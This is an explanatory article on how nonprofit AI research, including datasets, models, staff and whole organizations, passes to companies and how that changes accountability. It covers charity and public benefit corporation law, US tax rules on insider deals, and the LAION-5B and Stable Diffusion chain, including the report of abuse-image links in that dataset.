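# How nonprofit-to-commercial pipelines affect accountability in AI research organizations

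## What is a nonprofit-to-commercial pipeline, and who can hold it to account?

A nonprofit-to-commercial pipeline is a regular route by which a nonprofit's data, models, staff or assets reach a for-profit company. Artificial intelligence (AI) has several. In the mid-2010s, academia still produced most new AI models, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Companies now produce the vast majority, often with people, software and training data from nonprofits. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a charity and now does business through a company the charity controls.

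Accountability means that a named party can get information, block a decision, remove the decision-makers or win a legal remedy. Charities and companies answer to different people, so a research team that moves from one to the other gets new overseers as well as a new employer.

### Who owns it, who appoints the board, who gets the surplus

A nonprofit may make a profit, but, as the legal scholar Henry Hansmann (1981) explained in *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, it may not distribute that profit to the people who control it. It can pay them reasonable salaries, but it must keep any surplus and use it for the organization's purpose. For the same reason, it cannot issue ordinary shares, which combine a claim on profits with a vote on who runs the business. Nobody owns a nonprofit, so its founding documents must settle who picks the board. This can be voting members, an outside organization,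 or the sitting directors, who then choose their own successors.

A charity is a nonprofit with a legally binding public purpose. Trade associations and private clubs are also nonprofits, but they serve their members. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, a charity's assets are irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose, according to the California Department of Justice's *Guide for Charities*. Directors who lose interest may dissolve the organization, but they must give any remaining assets to another nonprofit with the same or similar aims. The attorney general, the state's chief law officer, supervises compliance with these rules on the public's behalf. The Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions About Tax-Exempt Organizations* explains that to qualify for federal tax exemption, a nonprofit must also meet the tests in the federal tax code, which for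 charities are in section 501(c)(3).

In an ordinary company, the shareholders own the business, elect the directors and receive the surplus through dividends or a rising share price. Young AI companies concentrate these rights among a few shareholders. Venture capital firms usually insist on board seats when they invest, and together they often hold most of the votes, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) describe in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*.

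A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose shareholders elect the board and take the surplus. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and against a public benefit named in its charter. In California, "public benefit corporation" is the legal name for an ordinary charity, but here PBC always means the for-profit kind.

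The right to profits and the right to appoint the board usually go together in a company, but lawyers can separate them. In *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), described a plan in which the charity would keep control of the company and also hold a stake in it. After the restructuring in October 2025, the charity held 26% of the new public benefit corporation (PBC) and Microsoft held 27%. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* treats this as the charity giving up nearly three-quarters of its control, which confuses the right to profits with the right to appoint the board. The 26% stake doesn't show whether the charity's control works in practice.

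### What travels

Datasets move most easily because a company can download them. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, largely on text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. Companies that make image generators have trained them on collections from the German nonprofit LAION.

Models move by the same route. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. GeekWire reported in March 2026 that Ai2 had released more than 300 models and related items, with over 33 million downloads.

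Researchers who move to a company take expertise that others can't get by downloading their work. After Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left that month, GeekWire later found that at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including the core of the group behind OLMo, the institute's main family of open language models. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*, three of the recruits were expected to keep their professorships at the University of Washington, so one person can hold both academic and commercial positions in the pipeline.

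Whole organizations can also move from nonprofit to commercial status. Apollo Research (2026), which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous behavior, announced in January that it was leaving the charity that had housed it as fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). A nonprofit can also spin off part of its work as a company. Farhadi had earlier co-founded Xnor.ai, an Ai2 spin-off that Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million.

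### Why start as a nonprofit, and why stop

The classic explanation for the nonprofit form is trust. Hansmann's example is a donor who pays ten dollars to send dried milk to hungry children in another country and cannot check that it arrived. A for-profit supplier could skimp and keep the difference, but nonprofit managers have less reason to do so because they may not keep the savings. Hansmann called such situations "contract failure" and listed scientific research among the goods affected by it. AI safety research fits this description well, because few donors can judge whether their money made any system safer.

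Later scholars doubt how far this goes. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point out that nonprofits also control breweries and furniture makers, whose customers can judge the product for themselves. Their explanation is a shared purpose, which can motivate staff and restrain managers where no shareholder is watching. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, goes further and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms. AI adds another reason for caution, because the ban on distributing profits restricts how a nonprofit pays out its money but not the salary a researcher can earn by leaving.

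The other attractions are more practical. Charities can accept tax-deductible gifts. Donors gave OpenAI roughly $137 million over its first four years, about a third of it from Elon Musk. A public mission also helps with hiring. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman offered ten leading researchers jobs at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would pay, and nine accepted. Nonprofit status can also ease access to data. The text and data mining exception in EU copyright law permits copying works for automated analysis, and its terms are broader for research organizations than for companies.

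AI research is expensive for a nonprofit. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020, and by early 2025 the cost of its latest model had passed $100 million. EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab that builds open models and maintains widely used training datasets, had an annual budget of under $3 million at the time. Its head, Stella Biderman, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that employees who left for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tripled or quadrupled their pay. Biderman had also turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million if the lab gave up its charitable status. Despite that refusal, foundations still ask how they can know that EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI."

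Ai2 had far more money than EleutherAI but ran into the same limit. Its board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit," and that the board had to ask whether chasing the technology giants was the best use of philanthropic money. Cost was not the only factor, since Ai2's main funder had also switched from paying for an annual budget to judging separate proposals. Apollo Research explained its own change more optimistically, saying that demand for its safety work was growing and that it expected to struggle to meet it at scale as a nonprofit.

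### Four powers, and who holds them

The table below uses California rules for the charity and Delaware rules for the PBC. It leaves out special arrangements such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board.

| Power | Charity | Ordinary company | PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get information | Anyone, for tax returns; the attorney general, by audit | Shareholders, through company records | Shareholders, who also get a report on the public benefit at least every two years |
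| Block a decision | The board; the attorney general, for a conversion to a business | The board; shareholders, on major votes; investors with contractual vetoes | Same as an ordinary company |
| Remove decision-makers | Voting members, if any; otherwise those the bylaws name; a court, if the attorney general sues | Shareholders | Shareholders |
| Win a remedy | The attorney general, directors, officers, members and a few others | Shareholders, often suing on the company's behalf | Shareholders, but only those with a large enough stake can enforce the balancing duty |

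The public appears to have the strongest means of holding the charity to account. Under the IRS's *Exempt organization public disclosure and availability requirements*, anyone may ask a tax-exempt organization for its application for exemption and its annual returns, which list what its top people earn. The returns reveal much less about research, and nothing about what went into a dataset.

The rest of the column depends heavily on California's attorney general, who can subpoena records, recover misspent money and ask a court to remove directors. A charity also needs the attorney general's written consent before it turns into a business. But the office oversees some 135,000 registered charities and generally stays out of boardroom disputes unless significant assets are at risk. An audit can take six months to a few years, and the findings remain confidential unless the state brings a formal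 case, so a donor who complains may never learn the outcome. The California Department of Justice's list of those who may sue for a breach of charitable trust does not include donors, unless they also hold some other position or a legal interest in the assets.

A PBC's public benefit is harder to enforce. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, who therefore cannot sue over it. The board also chooses the objectives and the standards for its report on the benefit, and must publish that report only if the company's charter or bylaws require it. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock can sue over the balancing duty, which means a $2 billion holding in an unlisted company worth $100 billion. Once a company lists on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough, so many more investors can sue.

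Those who do qualify have a hard case to win. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on what PBC directors owe shareholders when control of the company changes hands. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's account of the decision, describes the facts. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, was short of cash. Two of its lenders offered a rescue that let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, and could have raised their ownership from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who approved the deal. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control must try to get the best price reasonably available. The judge held that this rule cannot apply to a PBC, whose directors have to weigh more than price, and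 dismissed the case.

The law protects such a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake, and made a choice that a person of sound judgment could approve. The MPower shareholders challenged only the search for a better offer. They did not allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the students or the public benefit, and a later plaintiff who alleges this might do better. For now, the ruling allows a PBC board to put its mission ahead of the highest bid, but outsiders cannot use it to make the board do so.

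Being harmed by an AI product does not by itself give a person any of the powers in the table. Those harmed have to rely on general law, such as negligence or copyright, and identify the right defendant.

### Spreading research, or shedding responsibility

Supporters of the pipeline can point to work that would otherwise have stayed in a few companies or never happened. Ai2 publishes its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and code, so outsiders can inspect and build on them. Companies benefit from this kind of work, and some help fund it. The AI firms Hugging Face and Stability AI have funded EleutherAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia is backing a $152 million project at Ai2 with the US National Science Foundation. On this view, commercial use is the purpose of public research, and a safety group that can sell its services may protect more people than one that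 relies on grants.

Critics say that the people who profit are not the ones who answer for harm, and they doubt that a public-spirited legal form solves this problem. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) examines Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all profess to benefit humanity. The report concludes, according to the advance notice *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), that corporate structure alone does not keep such companies to their missions, and that financial pressure overwhelms the safeguards, increasingly so as stock market listings approach.

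The models that the OLMo team released at Ai2 remain open to everyone, and its members now have computing power at Microsoft that no charity was likely to buy them. But donors and taxpayers, who helped pay for the team's expertise, have no say over how Microsoft uses it, and Ai2's commitment to publish training data does not bind Microsoft. A charity can write conditions into the contract when it sells a dataset or a subsidiary, but it has much less bargaining power when its researchers resign.

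## What may a charity legally hand over to a business?

A US charity may sell a dataset to a company, license a model to it, or own the company. It may also publish its work for any company to use. But it may not let the people who run it, or a favored outsider, have charitable assets for less than they are worth. Most of the rules, in federal tax law and state charity law, govern who receives an asset and at what price, and few govern what the recipient does with it afterwards.

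### Why a ban on dividends is not enough

Hwang and Lund call Hansmann's theory of contract failure the leading economic explanation of nonprofits. It holds that donors trust nonprofits because they are banned from distributing profits. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* rejects as methodologically wrong the theory's comparison of what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. But even on Hansmann's account, the ban achieves little if managers can take the money in other ways. A charity that never pays a dividend can still overpay its founder, lend the founder money on easy terms, or sell the founder's company a model for a fraction of its value.

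Federal tax law closes these routes by prohibiting private inurement, which means that no part of a charity's net earnings may go to an insider. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025) interprets "net earnings" to include almost any use of the charity's assets by an insider, other than reasonable pay or a deal on terms that strangers would agree to. Anyone with real influence over the charity is an insider, whatever their title, and the ban applies to any amount. In one case in the guide, the family of a coma victim, Wendy Parker, controlled a foundation for coma victims and spent 30% of its income on her care. The Tax Court found inurement even though her need was real.

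The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) describes the most relevant precedent for an AI charity, a case in which board members of a psychiatric hospital bought the hospital for significantly less than its market value. The courts treated the discount as inurement.

A charity can also break the rules without enriching an insider. The prohibition on private benefit covers anyone, including a company with no link to the board, but it allows incidental benefits. According to the IRS guide, a private benefit is incidental if it is an unavoidable by-product of the public benefit and small by comparison. The IRS accepted a group that preserved a lake for public recreation, because nobody could improve the lake without also benefiting nearby property owners. It rejected a group that planted trees and cleared litter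 on a single city block and admitted only people who lived, owned property or did business there.

Trained staff can also be a private benefit. The American Campaign Academy taught people to work in political campaigns, and its graduates went to work for candidates of one party. In 1989 the Tax Court denied the school tax exemption because it benefited that party more than incidentally. If the graduates had spread across many employers, the benefit would have looked more like a by-product of education.

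### The tax on a cheap sale

Until the mid-1990s, the tax code's only specific penalty for inurement at a public charity was the loss of its exemption. Losing the exemption hurts the charity and its beneficiaries, while the insider may keep the gain. In 1996 Congress added section 4958, which taxes the insider. The IRS can still revoke the exemption, but according to its guide, it does so in practice only when the organization no longer qualifies as a charity.

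Section 4958 applies to an "excess benefit transaction," in which a charity gives a "disqualified person" more than it gets back. The US Code's *Taxes on excess benefit transactions* (2018) defines a disqualified person as anyone who had substantial influence over the charity at any time in the five years before the deal, their relatives, and any company in which these people together hold more than 35% of the votes. A founder who left the board three years ago is still covered. A large listed company that has hired the founder usually isn't, because the founder owns only a small share of it.

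Suppose a charity owns model weights worth $10 million and sells them for $4 million to a company in which the charity's founder has 60% of the votes. The excess benefit is $6 million.

| Payment | Who pays | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment to the charity | The company | $10 million − $4 million | $6 million, plus interest |
| Initial tax | The company | 25% of $6 million | $1.5 million |
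| Additional tax, without timely repayment | The company | 200% of $6 million | $12 million |
| Managers' tax | Directors and officers who knowingly took part | 10% of $6 million is $600,000, but a cap applies | $20,000 |

The company can avoid the $12 million by repaying the charity before the IRS assesses the initial tax or mails a formal notice of it. Otherwise its tax bill reaches $13.5 million. The tax goes to the government, so the charity recovers its loss only through the repayment.

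The penalty for managers is small. The $20,000 cap covers the whole transaction, so five directors who approved it would owe an average of $4,000 each for a decision that cost the charity $6 million. The tax may not apply if they relied on written advice from a lawyer, accountant or independent valuer.

Repayment must normally be in cash. If the charity agrees, the company can return the weights instead, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) it gets credit only for their value on the day of the sale or the day of return, whichever is lower. If newer models had cut the value of the weights to $3 million, the company would still owe another $3 million before interest. Returning the weights would also do little for the charity if the company had already used them to build something else.

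Private foundations, which typically get their money from a few sources such as one wealthy family, face a stricter rule. The Congressional Research Service explains that the tax on self-dealing applies even if the foundation gets a fair price. In the same example, the company would owe an initial tax of 10% on the full $10 million, or $1 million, and another $20 million if it failed to undo the sale in time.

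### Deciding what a model is worth

These calculations depend on the $10 million figure, which the two sides would dispute in a real case. The regulations let a charity's board protect itself. The IRS must presume that the price is fair if board members without a conflict of interest approve it in advance, rely on suitable evidence and record their reasons soon afterwards. A director does not count as independent if they work under the buyer's founder, or if they approve the founder's deal while the founder approves theirs.

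The evidence has to fit the asset. In one example from the regulations, a university relies on a national survey in which presidents' salaries range from $100,000 to $700,000 (reading the regulation's placeholder units as thousands). That range is too wide to justify a salary of $600,000, but figures for universities of similar size in the same region would be enough. For property, the regulations suggest independent appraisals or offers from open bidding.

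Good comparisons are scarce for AI models because companies seldom sell the weights of a single model on the open market, and a model's value can fall sharply when someone releases a better one. Once a board has met the three conditions, the IRS must produce enough contrary evidence to undermine the board's data. If the contract fixes the terms, that evidence must generally concern facts that existed when the parties signed, so the IRS cannot use a model's later success to show that the charity sold it too cheaply.

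The government can also lose a dispute over value. In the Caracci case, a family had moved its tax-exempt home-health agencies into companies it owned. In 2006, a federal appeals court accepted the family's valuation and found no excess benefit.

A board can use the same presumption for salaries, and the regulations let it compare the charity's pay with that of for-profit companies. An AI charity may therefore try to match commercial salaries if it can afford them. Under Section 4960 of the tax code, the charity itself owes a 21% tax on certain compensation above $1 million a year.

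### When a fair price still isn't enough

A charity's sale of assets to a business can be unlawful even at full price. The charity's directors hold its assets for the purpose stated in its founding documents, much as trustees hold property for a beneficiary. For this reason, lawyers call misuse of the assets a breach of charitable trust even when the charity is a corporation. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), describes a nonprofit's purpose as a binding commitment to the public that the law makes hard to abandon.

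Most sales cause no legal difficulty, because the charity holds the cash for the same purpose as it held the asset. Problems arise when the asset was the charity's means of carrying out that purpose. In 1977 a California appeals court considered the Queen of Angels Hospital, a charity that wanted to lease out its hospital and spend the rent on neighborhood clinics. Clinics are charitable too, but the court held that the charity had to keep operating a hospital because it held its assets for that purpose.

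*Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, applied similar reasoning to OpenAI, which was then planning to end its charity's control of the company and give the charity shares in return. The charity's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and the letter argued that no amount of money could serve that purpose as well as control of a leading AI company. It relied on Delaware case law under which a charity has no power to take an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to its purpose. On this view, approval by disinterested directors would not make the deal lawful.

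The argument's weakness is that directors have wide discretion over how to pursue a broad purpose. Under OpenAI's charter, which the letter quotes, OpenAI fulfills its mission if its work helps others achieve it. A board could use that sentence to defend a sale to a more careful developer, and perhaps to a less careful one. Founders who want a commitment to last would do better to write a specific duty into the charity's articles, such as publishing the training data for every model, because an attorney general could enforce that more easily than a promise to benefit humanity.

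### Owning the company instead

A charity may keep control of an asset by moving it into a company that it owns. The company pays tax on its profits but, unlike the charity, can sell shares to investors or give them to staff. It can also pay dividends to the charity, usually free of further tax. Section 4958 covers benefits that a charity provides indirectly, so the founder in the earlier example could not escape that section's tax by buying the weights from a subsidiary. Private foundations again face a tighter limit, since they and their insiders together may generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock.

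Tax law treats the subsidiary as a separate entity with its own business. To preserve that separation, the charity should leave daily management to the company's officers. But a charity that oversees the company too loosely may not notice when the company neglects the mission. The charity's directors must use their votes to advance the charitable purpose, while the directors of an ordinary subsidiary owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, including outside investors.

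The IRS has been more specific about partnerships, whose activities it attributes to the partners. A 1998 ruling compared two hospitals that charities ran jointly with for-profit firms. One charity chose three of the five board members under an agreement that put community health ahead of profit, and it kept its tax exemption. The other lost its exemption. It had half the board seats, its agreement had no such commitment, and an affiliate of its partner managed the hospital.

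Ellen Aprill, Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz examined the problem in *Board control of a charity's subsidiaries*, a paper about OpenAI. They concluded, in a passage that 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, quotes, that "protecting the charitable interests is likely to be a heroic task" given the incentives to make a profit. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its charity would keep control after all, Chan Loui saw promise in the plan but wanted the charity's powers spelled out, with some means of making the company respect them. "The words are great, but what's going to back that up?" she asked in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*

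A charity with a majority of the votes can replace the company's directors, but only after something has gone wrong and the charity has found out. To act earlier, its board needs a right to the company's internal information, the power to stop particular decisions, and advisers and staff who do not work for the company. OpenAI's 2019 structure let only a minority of the charity's directors hold financial stakes in the business, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. These rules did not cover employees. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui notes that the charity's staff had moved to the for-profit. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, the employees who wanted him back had a financial interest in the company, and few people were left to speak for the charity.

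### A gift, a sale and an open release

If the charity in the example gives its $10 million model to the founder's company for nothing, the whole value is an excess benefit. That brings an initial tax of $2.5 million, and another $20 million if the benefit is not repaid in time. The law is strict because the founder has influence on both sides and nobody is bargaining for the charity. It is also practical to enforce because the IRS can identify who gained, estimate how much, and demand repayment.

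A sale to an unconnected company gets less scrutiny. The charity's managers have no obvious reason to accept a low price, and section 4958 doesn't apply even if they bargain badly. In the 1999 United Cancer Council case, a federal appeals court held that a contract on poor terms for a charity did not by itself make the other party an insider. Directors who sell on poor terms might still have breached their duty of care, and the sale might still confer too much private benefit.

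Exclusive deals are more open to that second objection. In 1965, the IRS ruled on an organization that funded the design of farm machinery and could license the patents to selected manufacturers. The agency concluded that the work was meant to benefit those manufacturers and that any public benefit was indirect.

A company may, however, pay a charity for research and own the resulting patents. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) treats such research as in the public interest if the charity publishes substantially all the useful results promptly, though publication may wait long enough for patent applications. If the charity keeps the results secret for the sponsor's business reasons, the project becomes an unrelated business, whose profits are generally taxable. The same reasoning could apply to a charity that studies a company's AI model and agrees not to publish what it finds. The charity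 would probably keep its tax exemption if such work were a small part of its activities, so the ruling discourages secrecy but doesn't prevent it.

If the charity publishes the weights, the founder's company can download them like anyone else. A large AI company may gain far more than the founder does because it has the computing power to exploit them. But the charity has favored no buyer and given no discount that could be recovered, and it can cite public access as the benefit. Companies that use the model resemble the property owners around the lake. The insider rules therefore barely restrict open release, even when it transfers more value to business than an improper sale to an insider would.

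Openness does not guarantee tax exemption, though. GiftLaw's *Tax-Exempt Status Denied for Software Organization* (2026) reproduces a letter in which the IRS turned down a group that made free tools for mobile apps. The IRS held that providing software "for anyone to use for any purpose" was a substantial non-charitable activity. The group was also a weak candidate because its articles stated too broad a purpose and its only director hoped to receive a salary. But the IRS had used the same reasoning in 2014 against the Yorba Foundation, another open-source developer. The digital rights group EFF said this reasoning showed a misunderstanding of open source. Bloomberg Law's *IRS Denies Open-Source Software Company’s Tax-Exempt Request* (2025) reports that the IRS also refused a group that a for-profit company maintained and funded.

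These letters bind only the applicants, and the Open Source Initiative's *FOSS Nonprofits* lists several established open-source charities, including the Apache Software Foundation and the Mozilla Foundation. An AI lab that publishes its models as part of scientific research also has a better argument for charitable status than a group that only maintains software, because the 1976 ruling treats publication as a public benefit. The dispute is over whether the organization qualifies as a charity. If it does, it has no general duty under these rules to monitor what companies build with its work.

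The rules are even harder to apply to departing staff. Section 4958 applies only when the charity provides a benefit, and a researcher who resigns takes skills that the charity never owned. Trade secret law protects confidential information, but a lab that publishes its methods has few secrets. California courts also refuse to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The American Campaign Academy case could support an argument against a charity whose training program supplies one company almost exclusively. That argument would be much harder to make against a research institute whose staff choose to leave, even if most go to the same employer.

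### Who can take the matter to court

Only the IRS can impose the section 4958 taxes. Anyone may send it a complaint, but confidentiality rules prevent it from telling them what it did. In the example of the cheap sale, the founder's company keeps $6 million if nobody notices. If the IRS catches the deal and the company repays in time, the company loses $1.5 million in tax. Leaving aside interest, legal costs and reputation, the deal is profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 80%. The 200% tax gives the company a strong reason to repay once the IRS has found the deal, but it does much less to deter the deal beforehand.

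State attorneys general can enforce a charity's wider duty to use its assets for their charitable purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both had authority over OpenAI, because the charity had its assets in California and was incorporated in Delaware. In California, a charity must generally give the attorney general 20 days' notice before it disposes of all or substantially all its assets. A large institute could sell one dataset or model without reaching that threshold.

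Many states have only a handful of lawyers to supervise all their charities. A dispute about model weights needs technical experts and valuers, and the buyer can keep using the weights while the state investigates. Offices this small tend to concentrate on clear fraud and very large transactions, so they may never review a modest transfer on doubtful terms.

Directors can sue on the charity's behalf, and they have inside knowledge that regulators lack. But a board that chooses its own members can decline to reelect a critic. The California Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023) that a director who loses the seat after suing may continue the case.

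Donors usually cannot sue, because the law treats a completed gift as the charity's property. The exceptions are donors who reserved a right in the gift agreement or, in many states, set up a formal charitable trust. Some courts have gone further, as in 2001, when a New York appeals court let the widow of R. Brinkley Smithers, acting for his estate, sue a hospital over its use of his $10 million gift for treating alcoholism. Elon Musk's standing as a donor also became an issue in *Musk v. Altman*, his case against OpenAI.

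Germany relies more on an organization's own members for oversight. LAION, the image-dataset nonprofit, is a registered association. Under the German Civil Code, the members of such an association normally elect the board and can remove it. One-tenth of them can demand a general meeting unless the association's rules set a different share. Tax law bans excessive pay and payouts to members, and reserves the assets for charitable purposes if the association dissolves. The tax office checks compliance, but no official has an American attorney general's broad power to sue on the public's behalf. An association needs only seven members to register and can continue with three, so in a small one the board may include every member, leaving no other members to oversee it.

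## What happens when companies build on nonprofit datasets and models?

In August 2022 the London company Stability AI launched Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. Other organizations had collected the training images and designed the model. A US charity had archived the web pages, a German nonprofit had selected the images, and university researchers in Munich had developed the model with help from a startup. Stability bought nothing from either nonprofit, so the rules on selling charitable assets at a fair price did not apply.

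### From web archive to paid product

| Step | Who paid | Who chose the contents | Who earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl's web archive | Mostly the family trust of its founder, Gil Elbaz | Software that favors much-linked sites | Nobody directly, since the archive is free |
| LAION-5B, a list of image links and captions | Hugging Face and Stability AI, with unpaid volunteers doing the work | The volunteers, using an OpenAI model as a filter | Nobody directly, since the list is free |
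| The Stable Diffusion model | Stability AI for computing; the university and the startup Runway for staff | The researchers, from parts of LAION-5B | Nobody directly, since the weights are free |
| DreamStudio, a paid image service | Stability AI's investors and customers | Stability AI | Stability AI |

Common Crawl copies between three and five billion web pages in each monthly crawl. According to *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Common Crawl's software scores each site by how easily a reader could reach it through links from other sites, and takes more pages from sites with higher scores. Staff deliberately leave in hate speech because someone may want to study it, and they expect users to do their own filtering.

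Commercial use was part of the plan for Common Crawl from the start. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, had worked at Google and wanted small companies to have the kind of data that only a search giant could gather. He also founded Factual, a location-data business that used Common Crawl as one of its sources.

LAION's volunteers searched Common Crawl's files for images with a written description attached. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how they downloaded each image and ran it through CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They dropped English pairs scoring below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs. LAION published the captions and links but not the pictures, so anyone who wanted to train a model on the dataset had to download the images again.

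Christoph Schuhmann, the schoolteacher who co-founded LAION, told Bloomberg in 2023 that Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, had offered the volunteers free computing power. Schuhmann valued the first batch at $9,000 to $10,000.

Schuhmann and colleagues recommended LAION-5B for academic research only and wrote that "under no circumstance" should anyone put models into production using the dataset as it stood. But they released it under a Creative Commons license that permits commercial use, so a company could ignore their advice without violating the license. Stability could also argue that Stable Diffusion used selected parts of LAION-5B, such as images that software had rated as attractive, rather than the dataset as it stood.

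University ethics review, the usual check on research involving people, did not apply either. The University of Washington told LAION's collaborators there they did not need it because the data was public and they were not intervening in anyone's life.

The model came from Björn Ommer's group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and a researcher at Runway. Their method trains on a compressed version of each image instead of on every pixel, which takes much less computing. Stability supplied the computing, which Mostaque valued at about $600,000. The license for the weights allowed commercial use but, unlike LAION's license, banned a list of harmful uses, including the exploitation of minors. Anyone who passed the model on had to impose the same bans on recipients.

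Two months after the launch, Stability raised $101 million at a valuation of about $1 billion. Common Crawl and LAION had no stake in the company. The chain made Stability valuable long before the company made any profit. Stability's later costs far exceeded its revenue, and Mostaque resigned as chief executive in 2024.

### Is this data laundering?

The best-known criticism of these pipelines takes its name from *AI Data Laundering*, a September 2022 post by the technologist Andy Baio on the blog Waxy. Baio argued that universities and nonprofits can scrape the web with a stronger claim to be doing research than a company has, and that companies then build products on the published results without doing the scraping themselves. One of Baio's main examples was Meta, which had trained a video generator partly on 10.7 million clips that Oxford researchers had taken from the stock-footage site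 Shutterstock for noncommercial use. In Baio's view, the arrangement shields the company from accountability and perhaps from legal liability.

Stability's conduct fits much of this description. It helped pay for the dataset and the model's training, then sold the result. Without its money, LAION might have produced a smaller dataset or none.

Other parts of the chain fit less well. Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, long before anyone could have planned Stable Diffusion. Stability also advertised its support for LAION and the Munich group. A group of artists and the photo agency Getty Images each sued Stability in early 2023, so the nonprofit steps did not stop objectors from finding a company to sue. Whether those steps gave Stability a better defense depends on each country's copyright law. A company with enough money can also skip the nonprofit step. OpenAI itself gathered 400 million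 image-text pairs for CLIP and kept them private.

LAION published the address of every image and a search tool that artists could use to look for their own work. They could not do this with OpenAI's collection, so the origin of the data was easier to trace in the nonprofit chain than in the purely commercial one. The comparison to money laundering does not fit in this respect, because laundering hides where money came from. Stability could, however, avoid responsibility for choosing the pictures.

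Information about where data came from disappears when people combine datasets and repost them. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use to adapt language models to particular tasks. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated license, and more than half of the license entries contained errors. The auditors cut the share without a license to about 30% by checking the original papers and web pages. The correct license was often stricter than the one listed on the hosting site.

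A scholar may therefore release a dataset for academic use only, and a company may later download a copy labeled for commercial use. The company would then break the scholar's terms without knowing it, and the scholar would have no way of finding out. The audit didn't measure how often this happens, and it covered text collections, not image datasets like LAION-5B, whose license was permissive from the start.

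### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse images. Viewing or keeping such images is a crime, so Thiel avoided looking at them. Thiel took the links that LAION had scored as very likely to lead to explicit pictures and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces an image to a string of numbers, called a hash, and compares it with hashes of known abuse images. Thiel then searched for similar pictures and asked child-protection organizations to check the matches.

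The search produced 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed at least 1,008 of them. The confirmed entries amount to about one pair in 5.8 million, but possessing even one such image is illegal. The true number was probably higher because Thiel had examined only a subset of the files, many links no longer worked, and PhotoDNA recognizes only images that investigators have already catalogued. The images' effect on Stable Diffusion is less certain. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, but noted that a model can also produce abuse images by combining what it has learned about children and adult pornography.

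LAION could have anticipated that its dataset would contain illegal content, since its leaders had discussed the possibility in public chats as early as 2021, according to 404 Media. Schuhmann and colleagues had described a filter for such content but warned that their automatic filters were imperfect, and nobody could check billions of pictures by hand.

LAION withdrew its datasets within a day or so of the report. In August 2024 it issued a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford and child-protection groups. The withdrawal stopped new downloads from LAION, but because the datasets had been openly released, LAION had no list of existing users and could only make a public announcement and hope they would see it.

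Because LAION published links rather than images, the people most likely to possess illegal images were those who had followed its instructions and downloaded the pictures. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone with the full dataset had abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary measures to keep it out. Stanford therefore asked everyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to "delete them or work with intermediaries to clean the material" (Fortune, 2023), but it could not force them to comply.

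Trained models were even harder to recall. Deleting a picture from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, and the usual remedy is to train again on clean data. Stanford wanted websites to stop distributing models that were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and lacked safeguards. Runway, which had released that version, removed it from Hugging Face eight months later, in August 2024. By then users had made many copies and modified versions.

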